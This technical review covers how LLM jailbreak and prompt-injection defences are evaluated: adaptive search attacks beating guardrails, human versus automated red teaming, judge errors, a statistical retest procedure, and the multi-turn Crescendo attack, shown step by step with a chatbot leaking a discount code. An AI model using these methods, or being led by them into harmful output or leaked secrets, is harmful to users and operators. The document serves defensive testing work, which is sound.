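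Nasr and colleagues left out one important group of defences. In "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot add a tool call. The attack would certainly have failed in most of the study's scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a message before it can know what to do. Even so, the study's result applies to defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, not to every possible design.

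### What a fixed list of attacks misses

On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed attack and the search attack against the same combinations of model and defence, so the results can be compared directly. The fixed attack was a standard template supplied with the benchmark. The search attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
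|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini with no defence stopped every fixed attack, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who added any of these defences to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the fixed attacks would have measured a perfect score and could easily have credited the defence.

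Fixed lists of attacks overstate how well a defence works for two reasons. Attackers wrote the listed attacks for earlier models, and developers have since trained newer models and guardrails on the same or similar text. Real attackers can also write attacks unlike any on the list. In most uses of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases is still partly useful, but in security an attacker can deliberately choose the cases it doesn't handle.

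Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences gave no more protection than the undefended model. The GPT-5 Mini figures don't quite support this, since Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. Even a failed attack would not show that a defence works, since in their view an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

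### Human testers and automated attacks

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant in a tool's output, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. They did not know whether a defence was in place. At least one participant beat every challenge.

The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all of them, and the search attack succeeded in 69%. Much of the difference arises because a scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the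 attack.

Most individual submissions failed. On GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, no more than 2.4% of them worked against any of the defences. A submission counted as successful only if the agent completed the user's task as well as the attacker's. The submissions also included those from beginners and from people who sent in the same text repeatedly.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site where players attack protected language models, usually to extract a secret. Players who used some automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

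Crucible's score counts each player separately on each challenge, so every beginner who gives up lowers the human result. In the 29 shared scenarios, a beginner's failure didn't affect the result as long as someone else succeeded. Scored that way, Crucible's two groups did almost the same. Players working by hand alone solved 28 of the 30 challenges between them, and players using some automation solved 29.

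Automation also means different things in the two studies. Nasr and colleagues' search attack ran without human guidance once started. On Crucible, a person chose the idea and wrote a script to try variations of it. Mulla and colleagues counted a player as automated after any scripted session, even if the player had also attacked the challenge by hand. These mixed cases made up 187 of the 347 in the automated group and succeeded less often (63.1%) than the purely automated ones (76.9%).

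Volume and skill probably account for more of the gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual ones averaged 8. Players were not randomly assigned to a method, and those who can write a script may be better or more persistent attackers. Mulla and colleagues also acknowledge a bias in the comparison because players rarely automate a challenge they can solve in minutes. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and offers automated testing, so they have an interest in the result.

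The tasks also favoured different methods. One Crucible player's script extracted a hidden database entry on its 614th attempt, far more than most people would make by hand. Another player obtained a secret by hand in 12 attempts by recasting the request as a guessing game. The median successful solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. A script works well for trying hundreds of small variations when it can recognise the secret immediately. AgentDojo attacks have to fit plausibly into a particular message and task, which leaves more room for human judgement.

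Another measure is the number of different weaknesses each method finds with the same number of queries. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on the small open model gpt-oss-20b. Its automated search found 47 confirmed weaknesses, and human experts found 12. Limiting both to the same number of queries removes automation's advantage in volume, but the researchers had designed their search to cover all six of the categories they counted, so the measure still favoured it.

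A practical test can combine the two methods, with people choosing the approach and programs running the variations. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for automation that complements human judgement, as Microsoft did when it announced PyRIT.

### Variation between repeated generations

Every method in the loop depends on scoring a response, and the same prompt can produce very different responses. Angell and colleagues measured this variation for the paper *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They combined 33 jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests and had each model answer each of the 10,329 resulting prompts ten times. A judge scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

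Most prompts received the same score all ten times, but for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75. For nearly one in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. Some of this spread may come from the judge, which was itself a language model, but a tester who samples only one answer faces the same uncertainty either way.

Angell and colleagues therefore report two figures for each prompt. With ten answers scored s₁ to s₁₀, they define

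strength = (s₁ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, …, s₁₀)

A prompt that gets one fully harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. A tester who samples one of those answers has a 90% chance of recording the prompt as harmless. An automated attack that scores each candidate once can make the same mistake and discard a prompt that works.

Repeated attempts can also raise the success rate against stronger models. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Testers tried to inject instructions while the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, testers succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Since even 200 attempts left many scenarios unbroken, some must have been much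 harder to break than others, as Feng and colleagues found for harmful requests. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

### Results on models from 2026

Recent models still resist fixed attacks better than adaptive ones. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) attacked Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with automated jailbreaks. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded in no more than 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, usually within the first one or two revisions.

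Some current models fail even against fixed attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources, and tested them on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations from the same components, the numbers rose to 385 and 231. A program ran the attacks in both cases, so the improvement came from the tester's knowledge of what tends to work.

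Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target because these cost too much to run at that scale, and they describe their test as a minimum standard. Their automated judge also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol does exist and has been used to get the model's help with cyberattacks.

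In a similar case, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tests took place at different times, so OpenAI may have changed the safeguards in between.

Developers are still strengthening both the models and the guardrails around them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of Timm and colleagues' attacks, so much of its protection there probably came from the classifiers outside the model. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing and new automated attacks.

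### The value of making attacks expensive

Nasr and colleagues asked whether an attacker could break each defence, regardless of the effort and resources required. Defenders can reply that few attackers have the skill and computing power of researchers at three leading AI companies, and that a defence that stops the rest still prevents harm. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider guardrails useful against unsophisticated attackers.

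Some models have become much harder to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over a similar period. Davies leads the institute's red team, which has broken every system it has tested. He attributes the gains to investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models.

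Defenders also have more chances to notice a long attack. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, developed an automated attack that defeats some of the strongest commercial guardrails but triggers many alarms along the way. They recommend monitoring groups of interactions as well as individual ones. Mulla and colleagues advise limiting how fast a user can send requests. These measures do less against someone who can practise in private, for example by downloading a public guardrail and attacking the copy.

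Several of the twelve defences added little work for attackers. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, counting only scenarios where it eventually succeeded. PIGuard also cut the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

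Defenders also can't count on a jailbreak to make the model's answers less useful to an attacker. Earlier research found that complicated jailbreaks make a model less competent. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks. It averaged 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

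Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the tests, gives a figure of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An attacker who only wants an answer can choose whichever adequate model is cheapest to jailbreak, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it at almost no cost. But an attacker who plants instructions in a company's email has to deal with whichever model and defences that company uses, so stronger defences protect the company directly, even if other companies do nothing.

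## Eleven known jailbreaks rerun on twelve models

A company that builds on someone else's language model has to retest its application whenever the supplier replaces the model. The easiest way is to replay known attacks. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models and concluded that newer models are generally harder to jailbreak. They mainly aimed to build a more accurate judge of whether a jailbreak succeeded, and in their results, the choice of judge affected the measured success rate more than the choice of model did.

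### The models and the attacks

The researchers wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories such as harassment, violence and illicit activity. They applied each of the 11 methods to every question, which produced 660 attacks. Some methods wrap the question in a role-play or a story. Others hide it in computer code, put it in the past tense or spread it over several messages.

The targets were four Llama models from Meta and eight models from OpenAI. The oldest were Llama 2 7B, which has about seven billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newest was GPT-5.2.

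Some jailbreak methods refine their text by testing it on a model. Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini for this, partly to save money, and did not adapt the attacks to each target. A failure on GPT-5.2 therefore shows only that text developed on an older model did not work there. The same method might succeed if the text were refined on GPT-5.2 itself. The test represents an attacker who copies old jailbreaks, not one who adapts them as Nasr and colleagues did.

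### Success rates by model

None of the 12 models gave a complete answer to any of the 60 questions in their plain form. Adding up the results that Huang and colleagues give for each method produces these totals:

| Model | Successes in 660 attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 163 | 24.7% |
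| GPT-4o mini | 88 | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 9.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | 14.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 31 | 4.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 5.3% |

Huang and colleagues say the decline is particularly clear within a family of models. OpenAI's models broadly fit, since the rate fell from about 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 5% on GPT-5.2, although GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. The Llama models show no clear trend; the rate rose slightly from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, but a difference that small could be chance.

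An update can reduce the total number of successful attacks and still make a model more vulnerable to one method. Fewer attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 than against GPT-5.1 overall, and an automated rewriting method dropped from 11 successes in 60 to 2. But CodeChameleon, which disguises the question as an encrypted programming task, rose from 9 successes to 23. A company whose attackers favour that method would be worse off after the update.

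Larger models were sometimes easier to exploit than small ones. CodeChameleon succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts on GPT-4o mini, 14 on GPT-4o and 32 on GPT-4.1. Huang and colleagues explain that small models often fail to follow complicated instructions and give an incoherent or irrelevant answer, which counts as a failed attack. A low success rate can therefore reflect a model's limited ability, and attacks may succeed more often after a company upgrades to a more capable model.

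### How much the judge determines

To test judges, Huang and colleagues collected GPT-4o mini's responses to the attacks, removed those containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and labelled the remaining 330 by hand. A response counted as a success only if the model understood the harmful question and gave a complete, clear and relevant answer. Three people who independently labelled a sample of 100 agreed closely, with a score of 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

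The researchers then ran eight existing judging methods on the same responses. One came from *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreak methods. Another, StrongREJECT, scores whether the model refuses and how specific and convincing its answer is. The table compares five of the eight with the researchers' own judge. Its third column is calculated from the precision and recall they published.

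| Judge | Accuracy | Responses it marked as successes | Real successes it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a guardrail model | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 81% | 8% | 26% |
| HarmBench | 80% | 34% | 81% |
| PastTense | 69% | 42% | 75% |
| *JailbreakRadar* | 29% | 92% | 99% |
| JailMeter | 97% | 22% | 95% |

The human labels gave a success rate of 22%. Depending on the judge, a tester could have reported anything from 0% to 92% for the same responses.

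Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality. Llama Guard was right 78% of the time without finding a single jailbreak, because 78% of the responses were failures. The *JailbreakRadar* judge marked 305 responses as successes, but only 72 of them were. Suppose a repair turned every real success into a vague answer on the same topic. If the judge kept making the same errors, its reported success rate would fall only from 92% to about 91%, and the tester would conclude that the repair had done almost nothing.

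JailMeter is designed to avoid both faults by discarding irrelevant text before judging the response. It splits the response into short pieces and selects those relevant to the original question. It then checks the selection for relevance and padding, revises it if necessary, and judges whether the remaining pieces answer the question completely. This takes about ten calls to a language model and 54 seconds per response. For the test of 12 models, Huang and colleagues used a smaller version that needs one call and was 95% accurate.

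The figures probably overstate JailMeter's accuracy somewhat. The researchers wrote the definition of success that every judge had to match, while some of the other judges look for harmful content or policy breaches, so part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The researchers also recommended GPT-4o mini as the judge's underlying model partly because it did best on these same 330 responses. However, removing the refusals left out the easiest cases, which makes all the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. Every response came from GPT-4o mini, so the test does not establish how accurate JailMeter is on answers from GPT-5.2.

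### A false positive and a false negative

A false positive is a failed attack that the judge marks as a success. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a CodeChameleon prompt requested a book promoting violence against a group of people. The model appeared to comply by repeating the request and filling in a plan, but the plan's only steps were to research the topic, choose a group, outline the chapters and edit the manuscript. A judge that checks for willingness would count this as a jailbreak, while JailMeter marked it as a failure because the model had not written the requested content.

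A false negative is a successful attack that the judge misses. The simplest judges search the response for words such as "sorry" and treat any match as a refusal. *JailbreakRadar* points out that such a word does not always mean the attack failed. For example, a model might apologise for the sensitive nature of a subject and then answer the harmful question in full.

### Judge errors when comparing versions

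Testers can partly avoid the problem by using the same judge for both versions, but this works only if the judge makes the same errors on each. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the reported rate will then average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

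In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the judge's errors alone make the measured success rate 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if, for instance, the judge's true positive rate is 76% and its false positive rate 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second.

Real judges do behave this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe response that two judges often mistook for a harmful one, although they rarely made this mistake with other models. An update that changes how a model declines requests could therefore look like a change in security. Testers can check by labelling a sample of responses from each version by hand. If they estimate TPR and FPR for each version, they can also correct the reported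 rate r:

α = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Upgrading the judge creates a similar problem. Huang and colleagues found that JailMeter's accuracy fell from 97% to 91% when they replaced GPT-4o mini with the more capable GPT-4o. StrongREJECT detected none of the real successes when it ran on GPT-5.1, because the stronger model applied StrongREJECT's strict criteria more rigidly.

Crude judges are less of a problem when the models differ widely. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) scored 79 models with both a keyword judge and a language model. The two sets of success rates correlated at 0.86, so the judges would rank the models similarly. Successive versions of one model usually differ much less than the weakest and strongest of those 79, and judge errors can easily hide a small difference or create a false one.

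### A retest procedure

A new model is a reason to retest, and so are other changes to an application. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that an updated document store can alter an application's behaviour and that a router can change which model answers. The following procedure applies to any of these changes.

1. Save every successful attack in a regression set. Each entry needs the full record of the finding, the original harmful request without the jailbreak, and the program that generated the attack, if there was one. Testers should also confirm that a full answer would break the application's policy. When Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten published prompts about political activities, they found only one whose answer would clearly violate the supplier's policy.

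2. Fix the judge and the settings. This includes the judge's instructions and underlying model as well as the target's system prompt, temperature and reasoning mode. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models, they resisted one jailbreak scenario better with reasoning switched off than with it on. A tester who changed the model and the reasoning mode together could not tell which had made the difference.

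3. Run each attack on both versions, using a number of attempts chosen in advance. The plain requests should go through the same process, because repetition alone can break some of them.

4. Compare the versions attack by attack as well as in total. As the CodeChameleon results show, one method can become more effective while the overall rate falls.

5. Attack the new version afresh. Testers should run the attack programs again so that they produce text suited to the new model, and people should look for new approaches.

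The tester has to repeat step 3 on the old version because the regression set contains only attacks that worked. Suppose 100 attacks each have a 10% chance of success. About ten will work on the first attempt and enter the set. If the tester replays those ten once on the same unchanged model, only about one will work, and it will look as if 90% of the weaknesses have been fixed. Fresh attempts on both versions remove this error. If the supplier might withdraw the old version, the tester should make the fresh attempts on it while it is still available.

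Temperature needs particular care when a test reports whether an attack ever worked. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two small Llama 2 models repeatedly under 49 combinations of settings. The chance that a single attempt succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success. On the smaller model, simply repeating each request 50 times at a very high temperature succeeded at least once for 83% of another set of requests, close to the 88% that earlier researchers had reported for their best jailbreak on a similar test.

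Reusable attack programs reduce the work in step 5. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks as modules, taking an average of 28 minutes each. Their success rates averaged within 0.26 percentage points of the published ones, though individual attacks may differ by more. The project runs all 30 against ten models with the same requests and judge.

A company with many configurations may find it impractical to run the full procedure on each one. Helm and colleagues tried to predict a model's overall success rate from its answers to a few prompts and its resemblance to models they had already tested. Using 50 prompts instead of 2,622, their method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, where 1 is perfect. This can help a company decide what to test first, but the method relies on a fixed set of attacks, so it cannot replace attacking a new version directly.

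### Whether a difference is more than chance

Suppose an attack set succeeds 12 times in 200 attempts on the old version and 5 times in 200 on the new one. The rate has fallen from 6% to 2.5%, which looks like a large improvement. To find out whether chance could explain it, the tester first calculates the combined rate, 17 in 400 or 4.25%. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, the difference between them would have a standard error of

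√(0.0425 × 0.9575 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.020

The observed difference of 0.035 is about 1.7 standard errors, less than the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% threshold. Two equally vulnerable versions would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.4 to 7.4 percentage points, so the new version could be much better or slightly worse.

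Updates sometimes make a system easier to attack, so the test should allow for a change in either direction. Testing only for improvement would allow a lower threshold of 1.64, which the same result would pass, but the tester has to choose the threshold before seeing the results. If the true rates are 6% and 2.5%, the tester needs about 520 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

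This calculation assumes that all 400 attempts are independent. Repeating 20 attacks ten times each gives less information than trying 200 different attacks, because repetitions of the same attack share whatever makes it strong or weak.

If the tester runs 200 different attacks once on each version, it is better to compare the two results for each attack. Only the attacks whose outcome changed reveal a difference. Suppose 12 attacks worked on the old version and five on the new one. If those five were all among the 12, seven attacks stopped working and none started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.6% of the time. If none of the five were among the 12, then 12 attacks stopped working and five started, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time. The same totals can therefore be strong or weak evidence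 of a difference, so testers need to record the outcome of every attack.

Even zero successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 100 would fail.

At rates this low, a few judge errors can account for most of the reported successes. JailMeter wrongly marked 5 of the 257 failures in its test set as successes, or about 2%. A judge with that error rate would mark about four of 200 failed attacks as successes, nearly as many as the five in the example. Testers should read every response that the judge marks as a success and a sample of those it marks as failures.

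### Why replay is not enough

A model that has learned to refuse only the wording of the saved attacks will score perfectly on the regression set and still comply with a paraphrased attack. The PastTense method exploits this kind of gap by asking about a harmful activity as though it were history. In Huang and colleagues' test, it still worked on GPT-5.2 for 8 of the 60 questions.

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly old jailbreak wording becomes outdated. The researchers assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering ten months of 2023, and trained a guardrail on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because the popular jailbreaks had changed. A regression set from the first month would not have revealed this increase.

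Piet and colleagues then retrained the guardrail every week, using its own decisions as the correct labels. Over the whole period it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the guardrail they never retrained, when both wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. This retraining works only if new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the guardrail to label them correctly. On two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained guardrail caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful output.

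Piet and colleagues had more success with a method that does not rely on wording. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the harmful request, and combines the jailbreak with ten other requests. If the model's answers cover at least five types of harm, the method classifies the jailbreak as one that works generally. It caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks. It did worse than the retrained guardrail on ordinary jailbreaks, so they suggest using the two together.

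The speed of drift in this study is uncertain. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts are simulated uses of 76 jailbreaks from a sharing website, sampled according to users' votes. The researchers also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the guardrail, and determined attackers would probably change their methods faster.

Testers can apply the same idea to a regression set by pairing each saved jailbreak with new requests and each saved request with reworded jailbreaks. They can also withhold part of the set from the developers. If the new version resists only the attacks its developers have seen, it has probably learned the wording of those attacks.

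### Published figures for successive models

OpenAI has documented an update that made one of its models easier to jailbreak. Its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.2 compared the model's two versions with their predecessors on known jailbreaks. The Thinking version, which reasons before answering, improved, but the Instant version, which answers quickly, did worse. According to Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, the card reported that 87.8% of GPT-5.2 Instant's answers were safe, down from 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant.

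OpenAI found that errors by the automated judge explained part of the fall. The rest appeared to be a real regression on requests about illicit activities. The company had already removed prompts that all its models handled safely, so the figures overstate how often the full set of jailbreaks would work. OpenAI also reported that, in a separate test on difficult prompts, the share of safe answers to illicit requests rose from 85.6% to 95.3% for Thinking but fell from 85.3% to 82.7% for Instant. Huang and colleagues list their target only as GPT-5.2, which is not specific enough because the two versions can change in opposite directions.

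Moving to a new model generation can also reduce resistance. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases from four model families with the same 726 attack prompts, written by 26 professional red teamers. Human raters gave 82,256 harm ratings to the answers. The attack success rate rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the Claude models still had the lowest rates. It fell modestly in the Pixtral and Qwen families. These results run against Huang and colleagues' general conclusion, but the two studies used different prompts and judges, and about half the attacks may work differently on models that also accept images. Both findings can therefore hold for the attacks each study used.

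Outsiders often cannot compare models this way from suppliers' reports. For prompt injection, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published success rates for different kinds of agent and for repeated attempts. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but no separate figures for kinds of agent or repeated attempts, and Google's report on Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates.

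The strongest evidence of improvement comes from tests in which experts develop new attacks for each model, such as those behind the 40-fold rise in effort reported by the AI Security Institute. But a single figure can hide large differences in protection between subjects. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. A regression set drawn mainly from the best-protected subject would miss most of the weaknesses in the others.

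## Crescendo and attacks built up over a conversation

Most published jailbreaks fit the whole attack into one message, but a multi-turn attack spreads it over several, each of which may look harmless. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, all then at Microsoft, introduced the best-known example, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

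### How Crescendo works

Suppose an online shop puts a discount code in its chatbot's system prompt and instructs the model not to reveal it. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks for the code. An attacker using Crescendo starts with a harmless question about the kinds of promotion that shops run. The chatbot's answer mentions codes for returning customers, so the attacker asks for more about those, then about how shops make up such codes, and then for an example in the style the chatbot has just described. Each request goes only slightly further than the last answer. The attacker refers to that answer with phrases such as "the second one" and never mentions the secret code. If the chatbot refuses, the attacker goes back to a milder question and continues from there. The attack succeeds if one of the chatbot's examples is the real code.

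Russinovich and colleagues used this structure to obtain harmful text. They compare it to the "foot in the door" technique, which relies on people's tendency to agree to a larger request after agreeing to a small one. The model's refusal training fails because developers have concentrated on requests that are harmful on their own, and no message in a Crescendo conversation needs to be. A guardrail that checks one message at a time fails for the same reason.

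The shop can easily fix this by keeping the code out of the context window and having the glue code issue it after checking the customer's account. Developers can't do this with harmful knowledge that a model learned in training, so they have to rely on refusals and guardrails.

The attacker needs only ordinary access to a chatbot. But Russinovich and Salem (2025) point out in *Crescendo* that the application has to keep a conversation history, so the attack does not work on a system that answers each message separately.

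Many chat services make it easy to back up after a refusal because they let users edit a message and get a new answer. Editing the refused message also removes the refusal from the context window. Where a service had no edit button, Russinovich and colleagues started a new chat. They made at most four attempts per task and tried ten tasks by hand on each of seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and two Gemini models. Only one of the 70 combinations failed. In two others, a filter blocked the output, and the researchers confirmed the jailbreak by using the model without the filter. Such a filter can work because it checks the harmful text itself, regardless of the conversation that led to it.

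A small test on Llama 2 70B shows how much the later steps depend on the earlier ones. The goal was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The researchers first asked for a short history of English swearing, then for a history of that word, and then for a paragraph using "it". They measured the probability that the model would begin its reply with "Sure" instead of the "I" that opens most of its refusals. The probability was 99.9% after all three requests, but 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the last request named the word instead of using "it", even with the same earlier conversation. This was one short conversation with a model from 2023, and the first word of a reply is only a rough sign of what follows.

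### The automated version

Russinovich and colleagues also wrote a program, Crescendomation, that automates the attack and is now part of PyRIT. A language model, GPT-4 in their tests, writes each message after reading the target's last reply and a summary of the earlier ones. Other copies of GPT-4 judge the reply, check the judge's reasoning and look for refusals. After a refusal, the program deletes the exchange from the target's conversation but keeps it in its own record, so the attacking model can adapt to the refusal.

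The program ran ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks, with up to ten rounds and ten retreats per run. On GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of runs succeeded, and the program succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. On GPT-4, the best of the four rival methods averaged 40%. The average is a better measure of the attack's strength than the share of tasks with at least one success, because each task got ten tries.

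These results are dated, since newer models have replaced both targets. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Crescendo on three sets of harmful requests, with one attempt per request. It succeeded 48 to 64% of the time on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, but only 7 to 11% on gpt-oss-20b.

Russinovich and Salem report that the team told OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic about Crescendo three months before publication, and that one company worked with the team to improve its filters. The team also tested two defences that add a safety reminder to every prompt. These reduced the program's success rate on some tasks, but it still often succeeded, especially with more rounds or retreats. As of July 2025, Russinovich and Salem knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks apart from output filters.

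### Human testers in conversation

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers attacked four defended versions of the small model Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per harmful request. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked each claimed success and could pass the request to a third tester. A language model made the final check.

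The testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 requests against one defence, CYGNET, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Against the other three defences, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated single-message attacks. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

The researchers published 537 successful conversations, with 2,912 prompts, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It includes attacks on a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The testers, most of whom had no training in biology, recovered some of that knowledge, though less often than they broke the other defences.

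This comparison doesn't separate the effect of using human testers from the effect of allowing several messages. About 92% of the successful attacks on the 240 requests used more than one message, but the testers had no turn limit, and nobody checked whether a single message would have been enough. Li, Han and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated rates. They also tested the models without the separate guardrails that many real applications have.

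### A defence that held against single messages

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, ran the automated Crescendo attack against Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text moves far from its original pattern, which can turn a harmful answer into gibberish. In tests by the defence's developers, single-message attacks not used in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average.

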